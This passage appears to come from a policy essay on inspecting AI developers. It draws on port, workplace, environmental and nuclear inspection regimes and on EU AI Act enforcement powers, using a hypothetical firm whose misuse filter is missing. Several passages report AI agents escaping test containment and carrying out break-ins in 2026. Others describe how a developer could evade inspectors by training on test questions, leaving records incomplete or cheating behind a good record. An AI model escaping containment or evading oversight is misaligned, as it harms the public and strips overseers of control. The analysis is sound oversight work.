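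| **Incidents** | What happened, how serious it was, who found it and how soon the developer reported it | Inspect at once after a serious incident | Developers that monitor well find more incidents |
| **Corrections** | Time taken, whether an outsider checked the fix, and whether the problem came back | Lower the priority only after someone has verified the fix | A fix may close one route and leave others open |
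| **Results for related models** | Shared weights, filters, tools and staff | Apply a failure to every deployment that shares the faulty part | A newer model may be more capable than the one that passed |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Otherwise, Larkfield could keep a failure out of its record by refusing the inspection that would reveal it.

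The last row matters because Larkfield's deployments aren't independent. If 30 of the 40 use the same misuse filter and it fails in one of them, inspectors have reason to check all 30. But they may learn little about the public service from a mistake in the drug company's chemistry version. A pass in one deployment is weaker evidence about the others than a failure is, because a newer model may have abilities that the tested one lacked.

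Strict treatment should also extend beyond the deployment that failed. Each firm in Harrington's model makes one decision per period, but Larkfield makes 40. If only the failed deployment moved to the strict group, Larkfield could comply there and go on cheating in the other 39. Ports deal with this by taking a shipping company's whole fleet into account when they rate each of its ships.

### How little a short record proves

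Suppose inspectors have checked Larkfield's filter on 20 random days and found it working every time. If it actually failed on 14% of days, they would still see 20 clean results about 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, therefore, they can rule out only failure rates above about 14%. For *n* clean checks, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 clean checks in a row, or about 25 years of monthly checks. If each check caught only 80% of failures, 20 clean checks would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 17%.

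Larkfield would also have replaced the model many times in those 25 years. When it moves from version 4.1 to 4.2 after a month or two, inspectors must decide how much of the old record still applies. They could reasonably keep the results for parts that haven't changed, such as the filter, and start again for the new model's abilities. This avoids trusting a new model because of an old model's results, without discarding the whole record at each update, which would prevent any deployment from ever having a long one.

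A short record can still be enough for choosing inspections, because inspectors need only a rough idea of which deployments are worse than others. Suppose 5% of deployments have filters that fail half their checks, while the rest have filters that fail 1%. One failed check raises the chance that a deployment belongs to the bad group from 5% to 72%. Inspectors can reasonably move that deployment to the top of their list after this single result, even though 20 passed checks wouldn't justify certifying that a filter almost never fails.

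### Evidence from workplaces

The effect of inspections is hard to measure, and the effect of targeting them is even harder. Inspectors often visit a workplace, as they do a ship, after something has gone wrong, so its record would probably have improved without the visit. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons between inspected and uninspected workplaces can give highly inaccurate estimates of the effect of inspections, even when researchers adjust for differences between the workplaces.

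California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, made a better comparison possible by choosing some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers had also found no reduction in the firms' sales or credit ratings. This is good evidence that random inspections can prevent harm, at least in industries already known to be dangerous.

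A larger study examined whether OSHA could have better chosen which workplaces to inspect. Between 2001 and 2010, the agency used a survey of employers to make yearly lists of workplaces with high injury rates. When a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software randomly picked which ones to inspect. Inspectors arrived unannounced. The main sample has about 16,000 entries, counting a workplace once for each yearly list it appeared on.

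*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each OSHA inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Using machine learning, it estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the highest predicted number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

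OSHA never used either rule, so these gains are estimates. But Johnson and colleagues also built the rules from the 2001–2006 lists and tested them on the 2007–2010 lists. The benefits were similar to those from rules built on all ten years of data, so the results don't depend on information OSHA could have had only in hindsight.

The difference between the two rules could be larger for AI. Suppose Larkfield's public service has an expected harm of 1 (on an invented scale) and the drug company's version has an expected harm of 4. If the drug company runs its copy in its own data centre and can ignore Larkfield's corrections, an inspection of Larkfield might prevent only 10% of the harm from that copy, or 0.4. If an inspection would prevent 90% of the harm from the public service, or 0.9, then the public service is the better choice despite its lower expected harm.

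AI inspectors also lack data like OSHA's. Employers counted their injuries every year, and Johnson and colleagues had data on thousands of workplaces. There are only a few leading AI developers, and the most serious harms may not have happened yet. A model trained on so little data would mostly learn chance patterns, so AI inspectors would have to begin with simpler scores and their own judgement.

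### Evidence from inspectors' judgement in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who also ran the Gujarat audit experiment, tests how well inspectors choose which plants to inspect. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants picked at random, rather than letting the regulator pick the plants it suspected. The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly.

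One explanation is that the extra inspections mostly went to plants that were not extreme polluters. Without the experiment, half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. In the 2014 version of the paper, they also estimate that the average inspection cost plants in the experimental group about half as much as one in the ordinary group, because random inspections were less likely to reach the extreme polluters who faced expensive penalties.

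The small rise in compliance was measured in the experiment, but the threefold difference comes from a mathematical model that the researchers fitted to the experiment, so it depends more on their assumptions. Still, it is striking how well the regulator chose, given that the researchers themselves describe its information about pollution as poor. Inspectors of AI developers who have rough suspicions and a few staff complaints might also do much better than chance.

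A regulator that can choose which deployments to inspect can also spare its friends or pursue its critics. A verifier could limit this abuse by recording the reason for each choice before the inspection and later checking which reasons led to real findings.

### Records show where inspectors looked

Suppose Larkfield and a rival have equally good safeguards, and both would fail 5% of inspections. Inspectors have visited Larkfield 80 times and the rival 20 times. On average, they will have found four failures at Larkfield and one at the rival. If they send the next inspectors wherever they have found the most failures, they will go to Larkfield again and widen the gap.

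Using failure rates instead of counts solves this simple case, since 4 out of 80 is the same rate as 1 out of 20. Rates don't help if inspectors examine Larkfield more closely than its rival, as they may do with ships whose flag has a bad reputation.

Choosing some deployments at random gives the verifier an independent check. Suppose the inspectors choose four of their five deployments from the top ten and the fifth at random from the other 30. If both bad deployments are in the top ten, the chance of finding at least one falls from 78% to 67%. In return, if both are in the bottom 30, which the inspectors would never visit if they followed the ranking alone, they have a 6.7% chance of finding a problem each month. They would have about a one-in-three chance of catching a particular bad deployment there within a year.

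The random inspections also help test whether the ranking predicts failures. If the bottom 30 fail as often as the top ten under the same kind of inspection, it does not. One random inspection a month is too few to test this for Larkfield alone. Even 100 inspections, which would take more than eight years, would leave a wide margin of error, since five failures in 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Verifiers would have to pool results across developers, which requires them to test and record results in the same way.

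OSHA combined the two approaches differently. It first listed workplaces with high injury rates, then chose at random which of them to inspect. This sent most visits to workplaces with high reported injury rates and let researchers measure the effect of the visits, but it provided no information about workplaces that were never listed.

### Honest developers can look worse

OSHA used employers' self-reported injury rates to choose which firms to inspect. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* objected that relying on these rates alone sent inspectors to many fully compliant firms, which it called "sheep in wolves' clothing", and missed dangerous firms that reported their injuries inaccurately or hadn't yet had a serious accident. An AI developer that searches hard for incidents and reports all of them could likewise end up with a worse record than one that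 barely looks.

OSHA took some precautions against this. According to Johnson and colleagues, it audited a random sample of employers' reports against the injury logs they had to keep, and imposed large fines for inaccuracies. Each year it also put some employers on the inspection list because they hadn't answered the survey or had reported very low injury rates. The audits found little misreporting, but they couldn't detect an injury that the employer had left out of both its report and its log. An AI verifier that compared Larkfield's incident reports with Larkfield's own monitoring records would likewise miss any incident left out of both.

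The verifier can also make it cheaper to report a problem than to hide it. Suppose Larkfield finds an incident that inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering, and the fine for hiding it is 100. The expected cost of hiding it is 20, so Larkfield has a financial reason to report it only if the total cost of reporting, including any extra inspections that follow, is less than 20. If the verifier waives the fine but then inspects Larkfield every week for a year, reporting may cost more than that.

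Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations. Under the rules described in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008), a company can avoid all punitive penalties if it finds a violation through its own checks and reports it within 21 days, before the agency announces an inspection. It must normally fix the problem within 60 days, must not have committed the same violation at that site in the past three years, and must still pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule. In 2005, about 1,500 sites reported violations, while the EPA inspected or evaluated 21,000 of the 1.1 million sites it regulated.

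Stafford added this kind of reporting to Harrington's model, so that firms could leave the strict group either by passing an inspection or by reporting a violation. Firms then checked themselves and reported more. But for some, reporting an accidental violation became a cheaper way to leave the strict group than complying with the rules they were deliberately breaking, so they complied less. Stafford found that this happened only within a fairly small range of costs, but couldn't say how many real firms fell within it.

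Companies do seem to report mainly minor problems. Stafford cites an analysis by Pfaff and Sanchirico, who found that most violations reported in the policy's early years concerned paperwork. They suggested that companies might be using minor reports as "red herrings" to distract regulators from worse problems. Larkfield could do the same by reporting dozens of late documents while not mentioning its filter. A verifier could discourage this by reducing the fine for a reported problem but relaxing its checks only after the company passed an inspection.

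### Cheating behind a good record

In Harrington's model, firms with good records are the ones that cheat. Larkfield could likewise comply until inspectors visited it less often, then save money on safeguards until they caught it again. Choosing some inspections at random makes this riskier, but one or two random visits a year won't deter a company if cheating saves a lot of money.

Inspectors can make cheating riskier by also examining earlier years. Cason and Gangadharan describe a tax experiment by Alm and colleagues in which people complied more when getting caught led auditors to examine earlier years than when it led only to audits of future years. With only future audits, people cheated until they were audited and then complied for a while. Cason and Gangadharan note that pollution inspectors usually can't examine earlier years because they can't measure past emissions.

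AI inspectors could often detect past cheating, since a developer's logs may show whether a filter was running months ago. With the same numbers as before, if each visit covers only the current period, a firm that inspectors visit in one period out of ten complies only if the fine exceeds 100. If each visit also covers all the periods since the last one, inspectors will eventually catch all the cheating, and a fine of just over 19 per period of cheating is enough, even allowing for the delay before they catch it. This depends on Larkfield keeping complete logs that nobody can alter, so the verifier would have to treat missing logs as a serious failure.

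A permanent blacklist would be a cruder way to stop companies from exploiting a good record, and it works badly if inspectors make mistakes. If an inspection wrongly fails a compliant deployment 2% of the time, about half of all compliant deployments will have at least one false failure after three years of monthly inspections. Cason and Gangadharan note that if nobody can leave the strictest group, such errors eventually put every firm in it. Inspectors would then treat every firm alike again. Developers therefore need a way to appeal findings and to earn release from the strictest group.

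*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) acknowledges that using a "black box" to choose inspections raises concerns about transparency and fairness. But if a verifier published the whole scoring formula, a developer could work out which of its deployments were unlikely to be inspected. The verifier could publish the factors and their weights, let each developer correct errors in its own record, and keep the random selections secret until inspectors arrive.

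## What inspectors can compel, and what follows a failed inspection

Suppose an inspector picks the right deployment and finds that Larkfield's misuse filter isn't running on it. Nobody is safer until Larkfield switches the filter on, and Larkfield may leave it off for fear of losing too many customers. It might also have refused to let the inspector look. Inspectors therefore need legal powers to demand records, get access to systems and offices, order corrections, and restrict or withdraw a system that its developer won't correct. Ports have such powers over visiting ships and can even detain them.

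The European Union has gone furthest in creating similar powers for AI. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks them among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced models. The European Commission has been able to use them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

### The European sequence

The powers over general-purpose models range from asking questions to imposing fines. The European Commission's online edition of the AI Act sets them out in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101.

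| Step | When the Commission can take it | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| **Request for information** (Article 91) | To assess whether a company complies | Documents and any other necessary information |
| **Evaluation** (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model, for the AI Office or outside experts |
| **Measures** (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | Steps to comply, steps to reduce a risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
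| **Fine** (Article 101) | When a company intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a requested measure | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act calls the first three steps "requests", but a company that refuses one risks a fine. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for every ground.)

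The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission can demand when it evaluates a model: the weights, the source code, access to the machines that run the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. OpenAI's embedded assessors have no comparable powers. The Commission can also make the company stop logging the evaluators' activity, which would prevent Larkfield from learning the test questions and training on them.

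The Commission chooses the outside experts, so Larkfield can't pick a lenient one, although it can object to an expert who isn't independent. When judging independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, but such contracts don't automatically exclude the expert.

An evaluation under Article 92 gives access to the model, but not explicitly to the company's offices. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. Larkfield's public chatbot would qualify, but a prototype that only its engineers use might not.

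Article 93 could also slow enforcement, because the Commission must carry out an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" before it can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk. In an emergency, however, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if the evidence points to an infringement at first sight (a prima facie finding).

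Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the company and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can see the documents the findings mention, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the Commission has used so far

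So far, the Commission has publicly used only the first step. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it called informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserved formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, who wrote *Takeaways*, is at a firm that represents model providers. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. The AI Office titled the requests "Simple request for information". Companies may ignore a simple request about some AI systems, but Article 91 makes no such exception for general-purpose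 models.

The Commission's tone hardened after AI agents carried out break-ins that summer. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On 6 November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said it had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

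The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It has announced no evaluation, measure or fine against either company.

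Four months is a short time for this kind of work. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office also has fewer staff for the job. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

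Pour Demain and other groups have since asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Their open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), also says that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Stronger penalties won't help much if the AI Office can't tell which declarations are false.

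### Enforcement under SB 53 and under a contract

California's attorney general enforces SB 53 through lawsuits and can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident, misleads the public about its compliance, or doesn't follow its own framework. The statute doesn't let the state withdraw a model, although California's November proposals include emergency shutdowns.

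If two routes to Larkfield's model had no filter for 60 days, a court could count one violation, two or 120, so the maximum penalty could be anywhere from $1 million to $120 million. The good-faith exemption might protect Larkfield's statement that the filter covered all traffic, but it applies only to statements, so it wouldn't excuse the missing filter if Larkfield's framework required one.

An evaluator that has only a contract can't order Larkfield to do anything. If it finds the filter missing, it can tell Larkfield, publish whatever the contract allows, or resign. Resigning might alert the public that something is wrong, but a confidentiality agreement could stop the evaluator from explaining what. The evaluator would also lose the access it needs to check whether Larkfield fixed the problem.

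In Europe, the evaluator might be able to alert the AI Office, which could then demand the logs itself. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel through which contractors and others with a professional connection to a model provider can report to the office anonymously. But if only three outsiders knew about the filter, Larkfield could easily guess who reported it.

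### Larkfield's missing filter

Suppose the AI Office evaluates Larkfield in spring 2027, tests all 40 routes to its models, and finds two without a filter. One serves a European drug company, and Larkfield's engineers use the other to reach their version 5 prototype.

Larkfield would have to hear about the problem first, because it needs to fix it. The drug company should hear next, since it may have been relying on the filter. The implementing regulation protects business secrets and doesn't require the Commission to warn customers, although the authorities may publicise corrective measures in some cases, according to Mondaq. It would be reasonable to delay publishing the details until the route is closed, because attackers could use them to find it.

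The next decision is how much of the service to suspend. Suppose Larkfield sells €700,000 worth of services a day in the EU, of which the drug company accounts for €20,000. Closing the drug company's route for 21 days would cost Larkfield €420,000 in sales. Withdrawing the model from the whole EU for the same period would cost €14.7 million, mostly in sales to customers whose traffic was properly filtered.

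The Commission might have to decide before it is sure of the facts. If *q* is the chance that the finding is right, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the stop, then stopping makes sense when

*q* × *H* > *C*

Suppose the finding has an 80% chance of being right and leaving the route open for 21 days would cause €2 million of expected harm. The expected benefit of closing it is €1.6 million, well above €420,000. Closing it would be worthwhile even if the finding had only a one-in-four chance of being right. Withdrawing the whole model would prevent no extra harm from this fault, so the extra €14.3 million would buy nothing. (The costs to customers also belong in *C*, and they make the case for a narrow order stronger.)

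A longer withdrawal can cost more than any fine. Larkfield could be fined at most about €31 million, and it would lose that much in EU sales in 44 days. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a one-off penalty.

Larkfield would probably offer to fix the filter before it came to that. Under Article 93, the Commission can make such a commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen closed proceedings if Larkfield breaks the commitment or turns out to have supplied misleading information.

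Neither Article 93 nor the implementing regulation specifies what evidence should end a restriction. A promise or a screenshot wouldn't be enough, since Larkfield had already declared that the filter covered all traffic. At a minimum, inspectors would want a complete list of routes, checked against network records in case Larkfield left one out, and a successful test of the filter on each route. They would also need to know why Larkfield's own monitoring missed the gap, because the same failure could happen again.

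Inspectors could check whether the filter stays on by testing the repaired route at random times. If the filter worked in 59 tests in a row, they could say with 95% confidence that it was off less than about 5% of the time. Software could run these tests in a few days, so Larkfield wouldn't have to wait months to reopen the route. The inspectors would still have to search the logs for dangerous answers that customers received while the filter was missing.

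### When the inspector is wrong

Now suppose the drug company's route was filtered all along. The inspectors had used an account left over from an earlier test, for which Larkfield had switched off the filter at their request. By the time anyone notices the mistake, the drug company has lost three weeks of work because the route was closed, and Larkfield has lost €420,000.

The European rules do more to prevent such mistakes than to compensate for them. Larkfield can challenge the findings before any fine, and the court can cancel a fine afterwards, but the implementing regulation has no clause on compensation for a mistaken restriction. Larkfield could sue the EU for damages under general EU law, though it would have to show a sufficiently serious breach, and an honest error may not qualify. The main shipping conventions, by contrast, entitle shipowners to compensation if their ships are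 unduly detained.

If Larkfield bears the whole loss, the regulator has little financial reason to check its own work. But if the regulator had to pay for every error, a small office might hesitate to close a dangerous route because it couldn't afford to be wrong. As a compromise, the regulator could compensate direct losses when inspectors skipped a reasonable check, while the developer would bear the loss when its own poor records caused the confusion.

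A quick second test would prevent many of these disputes. The Commission could close the route at once and have another inspector repeat the test within a day. If each inspector independently made a mistake 2% of the time, both would be wrong only once in 2,500 cases. But the second inspector would have to use a new account, because any problem with the old one would affect both tests.

### What an order cannot bring back

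Larkfield can close a route to a model on its own servers within minutes. If the drug company runs a copy in its own data centre, Larkfield depends on the company to switch it off, so the contract should require this in advance.

Publishing a model's weights removes even that option. Anyone can download and copy them, then run the model without Larkfield's filter. The Commission could ask Larkfield to take down the download page and ask websites to remove their copies, but nobody could find and delete every copy on private computers. Inspectors would have to find a dangerous ability before the weights were published. Interim measures could help if inspectors had the evidence in time, but a model doesn't need the Commission's approval before release.

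An order to take a model off the market also doesn't restrict its internal use, so Larkfield could comply fully while its engineers kept using the version 5 prototype, which was never on sale. Reducing the danger would require an order about internal use, such as one to cut off the prototype's internet access or pause its training.

It isn't settled whether the AI Act allows this. The Act has exemptions for research and development before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that view, the Commission would have had no power over OpenAI's prototype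 until it escaped.

Another argument avoids this problem. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from developing them, as KultureGeek notes. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts accept this, the Commission could act on poor precautions before anything escapes. The argument is strongest when a company also sells general-purpose models in the EU, as OpenAI does. A company that had never sold one there could argue that it wasn't a provider.

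### Punishing the fault or the silence

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their summer break-ins, and both now expect formal proceedings. Virkkunen has said other companies have had incidents too, and Punto Informatico lists Google DeepMind and Meta among those she mentioned. Other companies might conclude that it is safer to disclose less, though there may be good reasons to start with OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the seriousness of the attacks.

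That is a reason to keep corrections separate from punishment. If Larkfield finds and reports its own missing filter, inspectors should still close the route, because the danger is the same whoever found the fault. They can be lenient with the fine instead, as the EPA is with companies that report their own violations. They could impose a moderate fine if an inspector found the fault first, and keep the largest fines for altered logs or repeated failures. Article 101 already requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of an infringement and any commitments the company made, but it doesn't mention whether the company reported itself.

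Leniency can weaken the incentive to comply, as it did for some firms in Stafford's model, and Larkfield's honesty afterwards doesn't undo the harm to someone hurt through the unfiltered route. Harsh sanctions also need to be believable to the developers they threaten. Withdrawing a popular model would disrupt many European businesses, and Bloomberg notes that even opening proceedings could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of targeting American companies. Larkfield might reasonably doubt that the Commission would withdraw its model over one missing filter, but it would have much less reason to doubt that the Commission would order it to close a single route by the end of the day.

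## How verifying a firm differs from verifying a vessel

Closing one of Larkfield's routes is much like detaining one ship, because the order stops the faulty part and leaves the rest of the business running. In other ways, an AI developer is not much like a shipping company. Port inspectors can assume that a ship will keep its identity and eventually enter a port, but AI inspectors can't make equivalent assumptions, although laws could provide substitutes. In a few respects, software is easier to inspect than a ship.

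### A hull and a file

Most large merchant ships have a seven-digit International Maritime Organization (IMO) number that stays with the hull from construction to scrapping. A ship's name and flag are easier to change. The Global Maritime Forum, a non-profit, describes two tankers that got into difficulty in the Bay of Gibraltar in February 2023, both of which had recently changed names and flags. An inspector can still use the IMO number to find such a ship's past detentions.

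Models have no such number, and the hashes of versions 4.1 and 4.2 of Larkfield's model don't show that the two are related. This makes inspection harder, but a register would solve most of the problem. The verifier could give each deployment a permanent number and list under it every version of the model, filter and system prompt, along with the earlier model that each model version came from. Larkfield might still close a deployment with a bad record and open the same model under a new number, as shipowners do when they move ships to newly formed companies. The register would have to copy the old deployment's record to the new one whenever the two shared a model.

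Copies of an AI model are also easier to inspect than ships built from the same plans, which rust at different rates and have to be boarded one by one. Files with the same hash are the same model, so inspectors can test its abilities once, even if a thousand servers run it. They would still have to check each server's settings, because these can change over time.

An inspector can find most of the evidence about a ship's condition on board. Larkfield's safety depends on a filter on one set of servers, a monitoring system on another, and a decision several managers made in a meeting. An inspector could examine every computer and still miss that nobody had the authority to delay a launch. Shipping has a smaller version of this problem, since the head office sets the maintenance budget. Under the International Safety Management Code, a shipping company needs one certificate for its management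 system, and each ship needs another to show that its crew follows that system. If the company loses its certificate, its ships lose theirs too. A verifier could likewise certify Larkfield's testing and decision-making separately from each deployment, and suspend the deployment certificates if the company failed its own verification.

Tests are also easier to repeat on software. An inspector can't sink a ship to see whether the crew gets into the lifeboats in time, but can send a copy of Larkfield's model ten thousand dangerous requests in an afternoon. This is safe only if the test environment keeps the model contained, which OpenAI's failed to do in July 2026.

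### Port calls and detentions

A ship has to enter port to unload, and inspectors can board it there. Inspectors can test an online AI service through its public interface at any hour, which is easier than waiting for a ship, but running the service never gives them an occasion to examine the models and records inside the company.

A law could require inspections at specific events, preferably ones that developers can't easily avoid or hide. Release to customers is the obvious trigger, but it comes too late for a prototype that does harm inside the company, much as port inspections miss a tanker that sails past without stopping. The start of a very large training run would be a better trigger because it is hard to hide. The first internal use of a new model would be the most useful trigger but also the easiest to hide, so inspectors would need access to the company's logs to enforce the requirement.

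Detaining a ship mainly hurts its owner and the people waiting for its cargo, and other ships can usually carry the next load. If a popular model went offline, hospitals, software companies and millions of other users could lose it at once, so inspectors would be under much more pressure to leave it running.

But unlike a shipowner, a developer can go back to an earlier version. If inspectors found a serious fault in version 4.2, Larkfield could return its customers to version 4.1 within hours, as long as 4.1 was still available and had a valid certificate. Regulators could require the largest developers to keep an inspected earlier version ready. This would take up some of their computing capacity, and it wouldn't help if both versions had the same fault. But it would make it much easier to impose a restriction on a service that many people depend on.

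### Rules and numbers

Ship inspectors apply agreed conventions, while AI inspectors must often first establish which standard applies. Government standards of the kind California proposed in November would help, but regulators can't write precise rules for properties that nobody knows how to measure. Inspectors could start with requirements as concrete as those for ships, such as whether a required filter is running and whether incident reports arrived on time, and leave questions of acceptable risk until better standards exist.

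But detailed rules don't guarantee enforcement. According to the Global Maritime Forum, flag states and port states often face little or no penalty for neglecting it.

Port inspectors also have far more cases to learn from than AI inspectors will, because there are few frontier developers. No inspection regime can change that, though verifiers could pool results from individual deployments. The advantage of having so few developers is that inspectors could realistically visit all of them.

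### When a developer's record predicts its next model

One ship's detention counts against the company's whole fleet. The closest equivalent for AI would be to count a failure in one deployment against all of Larkfield's other deployments, including those of models it hasn't released yet. The rule works for ships partly because a company's next ship is usually much like its last, but Larkfield's next model may differ greatly from its last even if its managers stay the same.

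How much the old record reveals depends on what inspectors recorded and what has changed:

| Part of Larkfield's record | A good guide to the next model if | A poor guide if |
|---|---|---|
| **It ran its tests as written** | The same team uses the same procedures | The new model needs tests that the team has never run |
| **It reported incidents promptly** | The same managers decide what to report | The new model's misbehaviour is harder to notice |
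| **Its filter blocked forbidden requests** | The filter, routes and kinds of request stay the same | The model gains new tools, or users find new ways round the filter |
| **Testers found no dangerous ability** | The new model is a small revision with similar abilities | The new model is much more capable |
| **Nobody has come to serious harm** | Abilities, users and safeguards are all similar | Any of these changes much |

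A new model can also raise the danger without affecting the record. Suppose Larkfield's filter receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month and blocks 95% of them, so 50 get through. Version 4.1 gives useful help with one of the 50, while the more capable Version 5 gives useful help with 20. The filter has performed as before, but dangerous answers are 20 times as common.

Inspectors should therefore give a developer credit for good conduct but very little for the harmlessness of its earlier models. After several years of honest records, Larkfield might earn shorter reviews of its paperwork, but a model from a much larger training run would still get a full inspection before anyone used it. Bad conduct should count against every new model, because a company that has deleted test results once could do it again. Some credit for good conduct must also carry over from one model to the next, or a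 developer that releases a new model every few months would have little reason to protect its record.

### Whether to sample the largest developers

Because there are so few leading AI developers, the case for inspecting only a sample is much weaker than it is for ships. Suppose there are six, one of them has a serious hidden fault, and inspectors visit two at random each year. Even if a visit always uncovers the fault, there is a 44% chance that inspectors won't find it within two years. Visiting all six would take only four more inspections a year, which is little extra work given that a missed fault could lead to catastrophe.

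Occasional visits also suit companies that change quickly poorly. Larkfield could release several models between inspections, and a new inspection team might spend its first weeks learning how the company works.

The main alternative is permanent supervision, in which inspectors work at the company all year. Inspectors who see the same colleagues every day may start to accept the company's habits, and every extra person with deep access increases the risk of leaks. Larkfield's staff might also become less careful if they assumed that the inspectors would catch their mistakes. A visiting team brings a fresh view, and a scarce specialist in biological weapons can inspect six companies instead of working full-time at one.

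Embedded evaluators are a step towards permanent supervision, but developers currently invite them and set their terms. American nuclear plants and large banks have had government supervisors for decades, and both have failed in ways that AI regulators could learn from.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own employees at nuclear power plants. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC's predecessor began a pilot in 1974, and 20 inspectors were at plants in 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island the following year sped up the programme, which covered every operating site by 1981.

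The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* describes how resident inspectors watch maintenance and tests, walk through the plant to check equipment, review how the operator corrects problems, and receive safety allegations. The NRC publishes an assessment every quarter. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports that each operating plant has two resident inspectors. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026), the agency's internal watchdog, counts 55 operating plants, so the programme needs roughly 110 people on site, besides the specialists who visit from regional offices.

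Resident inspectors still work by sampling. They can't check every pump and valve, so NRC procedures set a minimum and maximum number of items to examine. In 2025, NRC staff began telling inspectors to aim for the minimum instead of a number in between, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A regulator can therefore combine permanent supervision with sampling by placing staff at every company and having them sample its logs, routes and decisions.

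The programme's best-known failure happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where its owner, FirstEnergy, found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel in March 2002. Boric acid from leaking tubes had eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

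GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that the resident inspectors had seen the signs. Boric acid kept building up on the plant's air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before but had to be cleaned 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Rust and acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times. Leakage from unidentified sources had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, but the increase raised no concern because the NRC's limit was one gallon a minute.

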